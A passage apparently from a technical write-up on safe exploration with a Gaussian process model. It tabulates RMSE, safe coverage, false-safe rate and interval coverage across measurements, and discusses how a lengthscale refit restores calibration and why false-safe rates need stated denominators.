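| Measurements after the seed data | RMSE, whole safe region | RMSE, certified part | Safe coverage | False-safe rate | Violations so far | Interval coverage |
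|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 10% | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 35% | 0.4% | 0 | 88% |
| 50 (before the refit) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60% | 1.2% | 1 | 81% |
| 75 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 55% | 0.2% | 1 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 70% | 0.3% | 1 | 95% |

Over the first 25 measurements, the error on the certified set doubles because the set expands into regions with less data, while the error on the whole safe region falls. By measurement 50, the interval coverage has dropped to 81 per cent and the algorithm has certified 12 unsafe candidates. These make up 1.2 per cent of all candidates, 3 per cent of the unsafe ones and 3.2 per cent of the certified ones, so any report of a false-safe rate needs to include its denominator.

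The refit shortens the lengthscales. By measurement 75, coverage is 5 percentage points lower than before the refit, but the model is better calibrated and certifies only two unsafe candidates. The error has almost halved on the certified part but hardly changed on the whole safe region.

The last row describes the same run as the example with 423 certified candidates. Safe coverage is 70 per cent when calculated from the true safe region. Without knowing that region, researchers could have reported only a lower limit of 56 per cent. The split formula gives an RMSE of 0.83 on the uncertified 30 per cent of the safe region. This part accounts for 97 per cent of the total squared error, so learning f perfectly on the certified part would lower the overall RMSE by less than 0.01.
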